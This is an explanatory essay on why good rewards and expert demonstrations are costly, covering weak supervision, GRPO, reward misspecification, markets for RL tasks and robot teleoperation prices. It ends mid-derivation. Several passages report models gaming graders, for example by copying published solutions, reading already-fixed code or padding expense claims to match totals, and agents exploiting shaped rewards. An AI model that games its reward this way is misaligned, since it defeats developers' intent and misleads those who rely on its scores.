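# The cost of good rewards and expert demonstrations, and the case for learning from weaker supervision

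## How policies are trained, and what makes supervision weak

A policy is the rule by which an artificial agent chooses its next action from what it observes. In most current systems the rule is a neural network, which might turn camera images into motor commands or a question into the next word of an answer. Engineers train the network by adjusting its parameters until it acts well, which requires a signal of what acting well means. The signal is usually a reward, which is a number that scores an action or a finished attempt, or a demonstration, which is a recording of someone or something performing the task. Researchers call both of them supervision. Good supervision is expensive, and for some tasks nobody can supply it. *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) argued that learning systems should therefore use cheaper, lower-quality supervision.

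### Rewards and demonstrations

For example, a car might have to learn to park itself in a narrow bay. At each step $t$, the car is in a state $s_t$ (its position, angle and speed) and takes an action $a_t$ (turning the wheel or pressing the pedal). Under the policy $\pi$, the car picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a|s)$.

In reinforcement learning the car practises. It makes an attempt, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, a program or another model. Wang and colleagues write the quantity that training tries to raise as

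$$J_{RL}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the attempts the policy would produce. The discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 < \gamma \le 1$, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the grader gives 1 when the car first stands straight between the lines, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every earlier step. With $\gamma = 0.98$, a car that parks in 50 steps scores about 0.36 and one that takes 100 steps scores about 0.13, so the discount alone favours the quicker manoeuvre. The objective doesn't specify how to park, so the car must succeed by chance before training has a success to reinforce.

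Behavioural cloning replaces the practice with a good driver. The driver parks the car a few hundred times while a computer records each state together with the action the driver took in it. Training then maximises

$$J_{BC}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_E}\left[\log \pi(a|s)\right]$$

where $D_E$ is the collection of recorded pairs. In words: look up each situation the driver met, ask how probable the policy makes the driver's action, and take the average logarithm. If the driver turned left and the policy gives turning left a probability of 0.9, that pair contributes about −0.11; at 0.5 it contributes −0.69, and at 0.01 it contributes −4.6. The best possible score is 0, for a policy that is certain of every action the driver took. This method needs no grader, and the car need not move during training. The price is that the policy learns nothing about consequences. A small steering error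 can carry the car into a position that no recording contains, and further errors follow from there.

The two objectives are closely related. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, expresses several training methods for language models, including imitation and reinforcement learning, as one formula. Each update makes an action more or less likely, and a coefficient sets the direction and size of the change. In imitation, the actions come from the demonstrations and the coefficient is always 1, while in reinforcement learning, the actions come from the policy's own attempts and the coefficient depends on the reward. A bad demonstration therefore trains the policy towards a wrong action at full weight, whereas a bad reward gives the wrong weight, or even the wrong sign, to an action the policy took itself.

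### How language models learn from groups of attempts

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that has since become common for training language models to reason. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question. A grader gives each answer a reward $r_i$, often 1 if it matches the known result and 0 otherwise. Each answer's "advantage" is $(r_i - \bar{r})/\sigma$, where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

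$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, with a limit on how much each update can change the model. If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. In the basic version, every word of an answer gets the same advantage, including any mistakes made before reaching a correct result.

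When all the rewards in a group are equal, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model does not change. This happens often. A model that solves a question with probability $p$ produces such a group of $G$ answers with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) uses this formula to count wasted computation. With eight answers, this probability is under 1% for a question the model gets right half the time, 43% at a success rate of 90%, and 92% at either 99% or 1%. Questions that are far too easy or far too hard take as much computation to attempt as any others but usually leave the model unchanged. In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University discarded those groups and kept sampling until every question in the batch had both right and wrong answers. Added to several other changes, this step raised their model's score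 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers get the same grade. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and the grader passes one by mistake. That answer gets an advantage of +2.65, while a correct answer in an evenly split group gets +1, so a single false pass on a hard question can change the model more than a real success elsewhere. Some later variants of GRPO drop the division to reduce bias, but this gives less weight to rare successes on hard questions, which are often the ones worth learning from.

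### Four ways of being weak

Weak supervision means rewards, labels or demonstrations that cost less than the best available but are less accurate, complete or skilled. The phrase comes from research on classification. In *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning*, Zhou concluded that methods should work without full labels because labelling data is expensive. *Safe Weakly Supervised Learning* gives the field's usual division into incomplete, inexact and inaccurate labels. For policies, it helps to divide the inaccurate category further, because a policy changes its behaviour during training in response to the grader's mistakes, and only some mistakes reward it for doing so.

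Random error is the mildest case. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines it as error that, given the true outcome, depends on neither the task nor what the model did. Two noise rates then describe it completely: $e_+$, the probability that a good outcome is marked bad, and $e_-$, the probability that a bad outcome is marked good. If a cheap sensor in the parking bay misses one good parking in ten and passes one bad parking in five, whatever the car did, then a thousand good parkings earn about 900 rewards and a thousand bad ones about 200. Individual rewards are unreliable, but their averages still rank good parking above bad.

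A sensor mounted too high to detect the kerb passes every car with a wheel on the pavement. This error is systematic, meaning that it recurs in particular situations or for particular behaviour. More practice does not average it away, and if parking on the kerb is easier than parking properly, more practice makes things worse. The noise rates also change during training, because the policy can learn to trigger the error or to avoid it. Egashira and colleagues point out that a rate measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to how training ends. Graders for language models also make systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give the example of a program that compares strings of text and so may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". A model can adapt to that error by changing its format, but an error that passes wrong answers is more dangerous,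 because the model can adapt by giving those answers.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) compared systematic label errors with random ones. They trained simple "student" classifiers on science questions, using features taken from inside a language model. In one run, the labels came from weaker classifiers that saw only some of the features, so the students could in principle copy their mistakes exactly. The students did copy them, and ended up little more accurate than their labels. In the other run, the researchers flipped true labels at random until their accuracy matched that of the weaker classifiers. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. This was a small synthetic test, but Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of imperfect graders for language models, reach a similar view, that the structure of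 errors matters more than their rate.

Supervision can also be accurate but leave out most of what the learner needs. A grader that reports only whether the car ended up in the bay doesn't show which turn of the wheel went wrong. A video shot from the pavement shows where the car went but not what the driver's hands and feet did. For language models, there are often too few questions with known answers. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, count scarce data as one form of weak supervision, alongside noisy rewards and rewards computed from the model's own outputs. A noise rate doesn't measure missing information, and methods that correct for noise don't supply it.

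Finally, the source may be less skilled than one would like, as when a learner driver records the demonstrations or a small model labels the data for a large one. Such a source produces all the other faults at once. The learner's slips are close to random, a habit of turning too late is systematic, and parking in a single neat movement never appears in the recordings. Less skilled sources deserve their own category because, unlike a faulty sensor, they raise the question of whether the student can end up better than its teacher.

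### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues proposed a measure for answering that question, which they call performance gap recovered. It requires three results on the same test. The first is the weak supervisor's own score. Next comes the score of a stronger model trained on the weak supervisor's labels, and last the score of the same stronger model trained on correct labels, which serves as the ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes the measure out as

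$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

A value of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label pictures for a student that was a much better vision model. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of images. The student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. It therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, or 41.5% of the gap.

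A higher recovery does not always mean a better classifier. In the same experiment, a less capable student reached only 60.7% accuracy on AlexNet's labels, but it recovered more of the gap, 57.8%, because its ceiling was also lower, at 63.7%. Anyone choosing a system to use would therefore want the raw accuracy as well. The measure also breaks down when the weak supervisor already beats the ceiling, as *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes, and it becomes unstable when the two are close, because the denominator is nearly zero. It also leaves out money, so whether a recovery of 40% is good value depends on what the correct labels would have cost.

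### The argument for cheap signals

Wang and colleagues open their paper with the claim that good rewards and expert demonstrations are "either infeasible or prohibitively expensive" to obtain in practice, and go on to offer a single framework for learning from cheap substitutes. Set out in premises, the argument runs:

1. For many real tasks, good supervision is too expensive or cannot be had at all.
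2. Cheaper signals exist, and they still carry information about the right behaviour.
3. A suitable algorithm can extract that information and arrive at a policy close to the one that good supervision would have produced.
4. So designers should build learning systems to work with cheap signals.

Premise 1 is an economic claim that can be true one year and false the next. Evidence for it consists of wages, hours, equipment and computing bills, but the paper's introduction cites earlier work and gives no prices. The premise also combines two situations that call for different evidence. Egashira and colleagues describe a leading language model that may be too expensive to use as a grader, so a smaller model or a simple code checker replaces it. Burns and colleagues consider a system that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human could reliably evaluate at any wage. Lower prices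 would solve the first problem but not the second.

Premises 2 and 3 are technical. For random errors in a two-valued reward, premise 2 can be stated exactly as $e_+ + e_- < 1$. If the grader passes 60% of good attempts and 60% of bad ones, the error rates $e_+ = 0.4$ and $e_- = 0.6$ sum to 1, and the reward carries no information. If the sum exceeds 1, the reward favours bad attempts. There is no such simple test for systematic errors, because the signal's usefulness depends on which behaviour the policy drifts towards.

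For premise 3, Wang and colleagues supply an algorithm that penalises a policy for agreeing indiscriminately with its supervision, and they prove that under their assumptions it finds the best policy without knowing the noise rates. They assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true reward or the expert's true action, and never on the situation. Yet they motivate the problem with robot sensors that temperature and lighting disturb, and with human instructors who give very different feedback. The proof does not cover a sensor that fails in the dark, because its errors depend on the situation. *Safe Weakly Supervised Learning* adds a more general warning from classification, where more weakly labelled data sometimes makes the result worse.

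Each premise needs its own test because each can fail independently. Cheaper demonstrations would weaken premise 1 even if no algorithm changed, and an algorithm that fails under systematic error would still fail however expensive experts are. Even if all three premises hold, they show only that methods for weak supervision are worth having. A small amount of good supervision might still teach more than a large amount of weak supervision bought for the same money, so choosing between them for a given task requires a comparison at equal cost.

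Premise 3 is also awkward to test, because an experimenter needs good supervision to know how close a policy has come to the one that good supervision would have produced. Egashira and colleagues therefore used sums that a computer can check exactly, and Burns and colleagues used tasks that already had correct labels. Direct evidence for premise 3 thus comes from tasks where good supervision is available. Applying it to tasks that nobody can grade requires assuming that the errors there are similar in kind.

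## What it costs to build a reward that matches the intended behaviour

AI companies now buy much of their material for reinforcement learning from outside suppliers, so the claim that good rewards cost too much can be tested against market prices. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this trade for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. The interviewees worked for suppliers, the largest AI developers, or smaller new developers. The suppliers sell environments and tasks. An environment is the setting in which a model acts, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program with files to work on. A task is an instruction to do something there, together with a grader that scores the result.

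### From an idea to a working reward

Before a developer can train a model to file employees' expense claims, someone must decide what filing a claim properly involves. An accountant knows that a hotel bill can include a personal minibar charge and that two photographs can show the same receipt, while a programmer might think of neither. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that suppliers have software engineers build the environment, while accountants, doctors or lawyers on contract design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what earns a reward. One founder told Barber and Denain that domain knowledge and prompt-writing skill matter more for creating tasks than expertise in machine learning.

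The model can't practise on a real company's accounts, so engineers build a copy of the software. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a simple website replica at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging system Slack costs about $300,000, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees. Buyers can reuse a copy, perhaps for hundreds of tasks. Spread over 200 tasks, the simple replica adds $100 to the cost of each and the complex one adds $1,500. A cheap copy may not be worth buying, though. A researcher at one AI developer complained that suppliers commonly have a model throw together a buggy website that is useless for training.

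Programming tasks avoid much of this expense because the software and the checks often exist already. Kourabi and Patel give the example of SWE-rebench, a collection of such tasks. Its makers started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and kept those that the project's developers had accepted, that came with a clear description of the problem and that added or altered tests. A language model then worked out how to install each program, and the tests were run automatically before and after the change. The makers kept a task only if at least one test failed beforehand, every failing test passed afterwards and no other test broke. That left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the original changes. No expert had to write a grader for them, because the original programmers had written the tests for their own purposes.

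Few other kinds of work leave such tests behind. For the expense claim, the accountant might write out the correct entries, and a program would compare their amounts, categories and receipts with the model's. The slow part is listing every acceptable variant. A taxi to the airport, for example, may fit either of two categories. Where no program can make the comparison, experts write a list of criteria instead. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language account of people who train AI for a living, describes a project in which several hundred people wrote sample requests to a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

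Next, the builders look for ways to cheat their own grader. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked resistance to exploitation as the most important quality of a good task, meaning that a model should get a high score only by doing the work. A model may instead look up a published solution, or read a later version of the code with the bug already fixed. In the expense task, a grader that compared only the totals would pass a claim full of invented items that added up to the right amount. Someone who knows the work has to read the high-scoring attempts, tell real successes from false ones, fix whatever let the false ones through, and repeat the process. One founder said that this takes "many many iterations".

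A sound task can still be useless if it is too easy or too hard, because a group of attempts that all receive the same grade leaves the model unchanged. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. But if the true success rate is 2%, the model still has about a 27% chance of failing all 64 attempts ($0.98^{64}$), and about an 8% chance of failing all 128. A score of zero may therefore mean that the task is hard, or that nobody could pass it because the instructions omit something or the grader rejects the right answer. To find out which, builders use a blind solve, in which a second expert attempts the task without seeing the solution. This takes more expert time, on the tasks that are slowest to do. Some buyers still want a few tasks that the model never solves at first, because it may begin to solve them later in training.

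Quality checks continue for as long as production does, and interviewees considered them the main obstacle to growth. "Finding the experts isn't that hard," one founder said, but managing them and controlling the quality of their work is hard. A researcher at one of the newer developers worried about how to motivate contractors, verify their answers and stop them from using a language model to do the work. Supervisors need to know both the field and the models, and the same researcher said such people are not easy to find.

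### What developers pay

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, though especially complex software tasks occasionally reach $20,000. Two founders independently said that a buyer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much, which is roughly what a supplier would give up by not selling the same work to several developers. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Barber and Denain had no invoices to check these estimates against.

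These prices make it appealing to generate tasks automatically. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. Buying that many tasks at the usual prices would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. The computing needed to train on them is a further cost, which one supplier estimates at about $2,400 per task.

Much of the price of a hand-built task is wages. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to Bloomberg figures relayed in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Those rates are near the top of a wide range. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which a commercial job board compiles from public listings, gives each recruitment platform's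 median advertised rate. On 4 December 2026 the extremes were:

| Field | Lowest platform median, per hour | Highest platform median, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

The gap exists partly because platforms recruit in different countries. Advertised rates are also a poor guide to how much work people get. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for AI developers, says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, which is three hours' work at $45 an hour, the starting rate in one advertisement that 凤凰网 describes, or twenty minutes at $400 an hour.

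Mercor's accounts also show how wages turn into prices. In *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, 茄子 (2026) summarises in Chinese a report by the news site The Information on one of the company's financial documents. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build large general-purpose models. It pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so a developer spends about $1.50 for every dollar an expert earns. At that rate, an engineer who earns $120 an hour costs the developer $180 an hour, and a task priced between $200 and $2,000 pays for about one to eleven hours of the engineer's work. This conversion is rough, since other suppliers may keep a different share, but it fits the account of workers who spend hours on each task.

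Suppliers usually publicise a larger number, their annualised revenue or "run rate". Mercor's chief executive said that Mercor's run rate had passed $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). That figure is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, whereas doubling revenue for the first half of the year gives $1.2 billion. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) cautions that the company's revenue is gross, so it includes money passed on to contractors. Smaller suppliers quote run rates too. OOAK, a Paris startup that sells real company records for training agents, says that its own has passed $100 million (Dina, 2026, *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*).

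The largest developers can afford these sums. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. They compare this with OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research computing in 2026. A university group wanting 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each would need $1 million, which few such groups have. Whether good rewards are "prohibitively expensive", as Wang and colleagues put it, therefore depends on the buyer, and may also depend on the year. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers partly to drive prices down.

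### Why money alone does not produce the right reward

A reward can be expensive to build and still fail to match the intended behaviour. In an overview of agents that exploit loopholes, Google DeepMind (2020) attributed this behaviour to misspecified tasks rather than flaws in the learning algorithm. A better algorithm doesn't fix the problem, because it only finds the highest-scoring behaviour more reliably, whether or not that behaviour was intended.

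Wrong specifications are common because designers write down what they can measure, which usually leaves out some of what they want. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a reward for a self-driving car might have to include: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers and the climate. The designer must express each as a number and combine them into one score. Passengers, manufacturers and residents would choose different weights, and the right weights may differ between regions. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure how well a reward serves all these people. Without such a measure, a developer that spends more on a reward can't tell how much closer it has come to the behaviour it wants.

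They then examined the rewards in 19 published studies of reinforcement learning for driving. For ten of the studies, they tried to reconstruct the full reward, usually by writing to the researchers. They applied eight simple checks, and most of the rewards failed the first three.

One check is whether a reward describes how to drive instead of what driving should achieve. At least 13 of the 19 rewards described how to drive, and another two arguably did. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably.

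Another check is to calculate how much risk is worth taking under a given reward. Suppose a designer pays 1 point per kilometre and deducts 100 points for a crash. If the chance of a crash in any kilometre is $p$, the average reward per kilometre is $1 - 100p$, which is positive whenever $p$ is below 0.01. A car that crashes every 150 kilometres scores better than one that stays parked, so the penalty is less severe than it looks. A designer who would accept no more than one crash in a million kilometres needs a penalty of a million points. Knox and colleagues recommend comparing the calculated risk with a level that people find acceptable.

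Designers reward good habits because a reward for success alone may come too rarely to learn from. This practice, called reward shaping, easily changes the task. For example, the car that earns 1 point for parking could also earn 0.1 for every step it spends near the bay. If it arrives near the bay at step 10 of a possible 60 and parks ten steps later, which ends the attempt, it collects 2 points. If it instead waits beside the bay until time runs out, it collects 5.

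In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to give hints without this side effect. The designer assigns every state a value $\Phi(s)$, which could be higher the closer the car is to the bay. Each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an additional

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The car gains points by approaching and loses them by backing away. Over a whole attempt the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted extras add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, provided that $\Phi$ is zero once the attempt has ended. This total depends only on where the car started, so the hints can't alter which policy is best. But the guarantee covers only the hints, and a main reward that ignores pedestrians will still ignore them.

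In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how specialists choose rewards. Of the 24 reinforcement learning experts they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error, training an agent, looking at what it did and adjusting the reward. The researchers then gave 30 experts a deliberately simple problem. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it should spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

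Even so, 53% of them produced a reward whose best policy was not the one they intended. Booth and colleagues trace the mistake to the experts judging how good each situation was compared with the others, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over the whole attempt. The parking reward above has the same fault. It reasonably gives ten times more for being in the bay than for being near it, but waiting outside earns a larger total.

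In the experiment, tuning also left 68% of the experts' rewards overfitted, meaning that they suited the chosen algorithm or settings at the expense of others. To see how general this was, the researchers trained agents on 5,196 candidate rewards for the same problem while varying the discount factor, the learning rate and the algorithm. The rankings of the rewards were largely uncorrelated from one set-up to the next. A developer that pays for more rounds of trial and error may therefore get a reward that works better with its present algorithm without being any closer to the intended behaviour.

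Both studies concern hand-written numerical rewards and predate the current market in tasks for language models. They are not independent, because Knox worked on both. Many of today's tasks are graded only as pass or fail, and a model that already succeeds 2% of the time needs no hints. The findings probably apply more to graders that award points for separate criteria, because an expert still decides what each criterion is worth on its own, while training raises the total.

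### Tasks that are costly to grade and tasks that nobody can grade

For some work, good rewards are scarce only because grading takes experts' time, which is expensive. Kourabi and Patel describe GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional tasks such as filing a tax return for a fictitious person. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience helped create the tasks, many of which take a person several hours. Experts also grade the results by choosing between a model's work and a human professional's. Producing a reward this way is slow and expensive, but a developer with enough money can do it.

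Much ordinary work seems to be in this position. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 public AI tests to official descriptions of American jobs. Only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five test questions. The tests covered 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells such tests and benefits if the gap looks large, and its count leaves out the private tasks that developers train on. A missing test may also still be possible to write, since medicine, for example, has plenty of experts who could grade a diagnosis or a treatment plan.

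For other kinds of work, spending more does not remove the difficulty. 凤凰网 points out that no objective test can establish whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good, and that AI companies have responded by paying professionals billions of dollars to write criteria. These criteria replace the question of whether the work is good with an easier one. Graders can agree on whether an analysis states its assumptions and cites the right accounts, and still not know whether its advice is sound. Programming has the same problem. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests while some make better design decisions. A reviewer can assess some of the design quality now, but can only guess how easily other programmers will be able to change the code in three years.

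The obstacle to a good reward is cost if several competent graders with unlimited time would reach the same verdict and later events would confirm it. Cheaper experts or better tools would then remove the obstacle. Sometimes the graders would still disagree because they want different things, as passengers and pedestrians might about how a car should drive. Someone then has to decide whose preferences count before there is a correct reward to approximate. The graders might also agree and be wrong, as could happen with the million lines of code that Burns and colleagues imagine, if nobody could find the flaws. Hiring more of the same experts would then make the grades more consistent but not more accurate, and a developer could not use those grades to measure the noise rate of a cheaper grader.

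## What it costs to collect expert demonstrations

A demonstration avoids some of the difficulty of defining good work. An accountant who can't list every acceptable way to file an expense claim can still file one. But someone has to do the work and record it in a form that a policy can copy. This is clearest with robots. The internet has a vast supply of text for a language model to imitate, but very few records of housework that include motor commands. As Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) note in *DROID*, training a robot to handle objects usually requires records of both what the robot observed and what it did, which are hard to scrape from the web.

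### What an hour of robot demonstrations requires

Most robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the commands. According to *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026), this requires a robot, a control rig, a trained operator for the whole session, a staged scene and ongoing maintenance. A second person often helps run the session and puts the objects back after each attempt.

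Equipment is no longer the main obstacle. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALOHA, a station with two pairs of arms in which the operator moves the smaller pair by hand and the larger pair copies the movement in front of four cameras. The four arms cost about $17,800 and the whole station under $20,000, roughly the price of a single standard research arm. *Mobile ALOHA* (2024) put the same design on wheels for under $32,000. *MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed station that can be built for less than $6,000. Spread over 1,000 recorded hours, a $20,000 station adds $20 to the cost of each hour and a $6,000 station adds $6. These figures exclude repairs. *ALOHA 2* (2024) lists fragile hardware and awkward controls, as well as price, among the things that limit how much data a laboratory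 can collect.

People's time is harder to save. An ALOHA operator needs 8 to 14 seconds to open a small cup or push a battery into a remote control. Zhao and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations for most tasks. The 10 to 20 minutes of data for each task took 30 to 60 minutes to collect because operators made mistakes and had to reset the scene. Robots with humanlike hands are especially hard to steer because the operator must coordinate many joints at once. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, used two people per session on such robots. Each person-hour produced 14 minutes of demonstration, or 38 attempts, so an hour of recordings takes more than four person-hours.

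Recording varied demonstrations takes even longer. For DROID, a public collection of robot demonstrations, 50 people at 13 institutions used 18 copies of the same robot and took 12 months to record 350 hours, or seven hours per person. For every session, they wheeled the robot to a new place, positioned and calibrated the cameras, and typed in the tasks that the scene allowed. They moved on after about 20 minutes of recording, eventually covering 564 scenes in 52 buildings. The 350 hours contain 76,000 successful attempts. Another 16,000 attempts, about one in six, failed. Crowd workers then wrote up to three instructions for each success. When Fang and colleagues reused the collection two years later, they still had to cut out long pauses and rewrite the instructions first.

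With help from an outside company, Fang and colleagues recorded 720 hours in two months, about twelve times DROID's monthly rate. They used one standard station and strictly limited how often an operator could retry and how long the arms could stand idle.

### What the hour costs

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *DemoFoundry*, put the price of teleoperated data at $290 per usable hour, including processing. At that price, a 30-second demonstration costs about $2.42. They took the figure from a blog post, *How Much Does Robot Data Collection Cost in 2026?*, by Robotics Center of Silicon Valley. The company sells robots and data collection, so the figure is closer to a supplier's quotation than to a research result. It is at least plausible, because at 14 minutes of usable data per person-hour, it leaves about $68 for each hour of work to cover wages, equipment and checking.

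A small project will pay far more per demonstration. According to the same blog post, hardware, labour and processing can each easily cost $10,000 or more. Together they would then cost at least $30,000, or $60 per demonstration for a project that collects 500. The $2.42 price therefore applies to an operation that is already running and can spread its fixed costs over many demonstrations.

Costs also depend on location. According to the newsletter insidecm, in *what a robot hour actually costs*, robot data in China sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour (roughly $70 to $140), and collectors earn 21 to 26 yuan per hour of their shift. If Chinese stations need as much labour as Lee and colleagues' did, wages make up a tenth to a fifth of that price. The newsletter notes that there is no figure for how many usable hours a robot and its operator produce in a day.

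Existing collections look affordable even at the American price. The table shows what that price would imply for DROID, Fang and colleagues' recordings, the public collection AgiBot World, and the private data behind π0, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. The hours for the last two come from Ma and colleagues. The costs are illustrative, not what anyone paid.

| Collection | Hours | How people collected it | Cost at $290 an hour |
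|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | 50 people, 12 months | $0.1 million |
| MolmoAct2 | 720 | Standard two-armed stations, two months | $0.2 million |
| AgiBot World | 2,976 | Fleet of 100 robots | $0.9 million |
| π0 | More than 10,000 | Company's own fleet, seven kinds of robot | More than $2.9 million |

Ma and colleagues put the entire public supply at about 20,000 hours, which would cost $5.8 million. A large AI developer could easily afford that, but robot developers want far more data, and the cost rises in proportion because every additional hour needs another hour of a robot and its operators. A million hours would cost $290 million and, at Lee and colleagues' rate, occupy more than 2,000 full-time workers for a year. Videos of people using their own hands are much cheaper to record, but they contain no robot actions.

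Software can also produce demonstrations. In *DemoFoundry*, a language model writes a program that performs the task in a simulator, and a video model turns the successful runs into realistic footage. The paper estimates a one-time cost of $9 per task plus about $0.77 per demonstration, which makes the method cheaper than teleoperation from the sixth demonstration onwards. In tests on a real robot with three tabletop tasks, a policy trained on 50 generated demonstrations per task succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 62% for a policy trained on 50 real ones. With 200 generated demonstrations, the success rate rose to 86%. The cost estimate excludes training the video model, which learned from recordings of real robots. The results still weaken the claim that good demonstrations are too expensive, at least for tasks that a simulator can reproduce.

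### Expert-written answers for language models

A language model can clone an expert the way a robot does, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the action. Training on ordinary text already teaches the model a lot, so the expert has to supply only what that text lacks, which in 2022 was mainly the habit of answering requests. For *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to requests, some from OpenAI's users and some that the contractors made up. The training set had about 13,000 requests, and the model trained on it became the starting point for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Many of the requests, such as summarising a passage or suggesting ideas, needed a careful writer more than a specialist.

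The work has since become slower and more specialised. 凤凰网 describes contractors who spent hours on each task. Suppose an answer takes three hours at $45 an hour, and the supplier keeps a third of what the developer pays. Each answer then costs the developer about $200, and a set as large as InstructGPT's would cost $2.6 million. Hiring specialists at higher rates would multiply that cost several times.

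A worked solution takes longer to write than an answer. An accountant can state the tax due in one line, which is enough for a program to grade a model's attempts. To demonstrate the calculation, the accountant must also write down each rule, deduction and intermediate sum. Experts skip steps they take without thinking, and they usually delete their mistakes before handing in the solution. A model trained on such solutions gets examples of correct calculations, but none of someone noticing a mistake halfway through and going back to fix it.

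### Why demonstrations must be both many and good

Robots have the same difficulty. Good drivers rarely come close to hitting the neighbouring car, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover after a small steering error brings them that close.

To see how fast the damage grows, suppose that an attempt has $T$ steps, and that the policy loses one point for each step on which it behaves wrongly. In the situations that the expert recorded, it errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step. In the worst case a single error takes it so far from the recordings that it gets every later step wrong as well. An error at step $t$ then costs $T - t + 1$ points. Adding up the contributions of all the steps gives at most

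$$\epsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of $T$. An attempt that is twice as long can lose about four times as much. If $\epsilon$ is only an average over the attempt, the errors may all fall near the start, where they do the most damage. The general guarantee is therefore about twice as large:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

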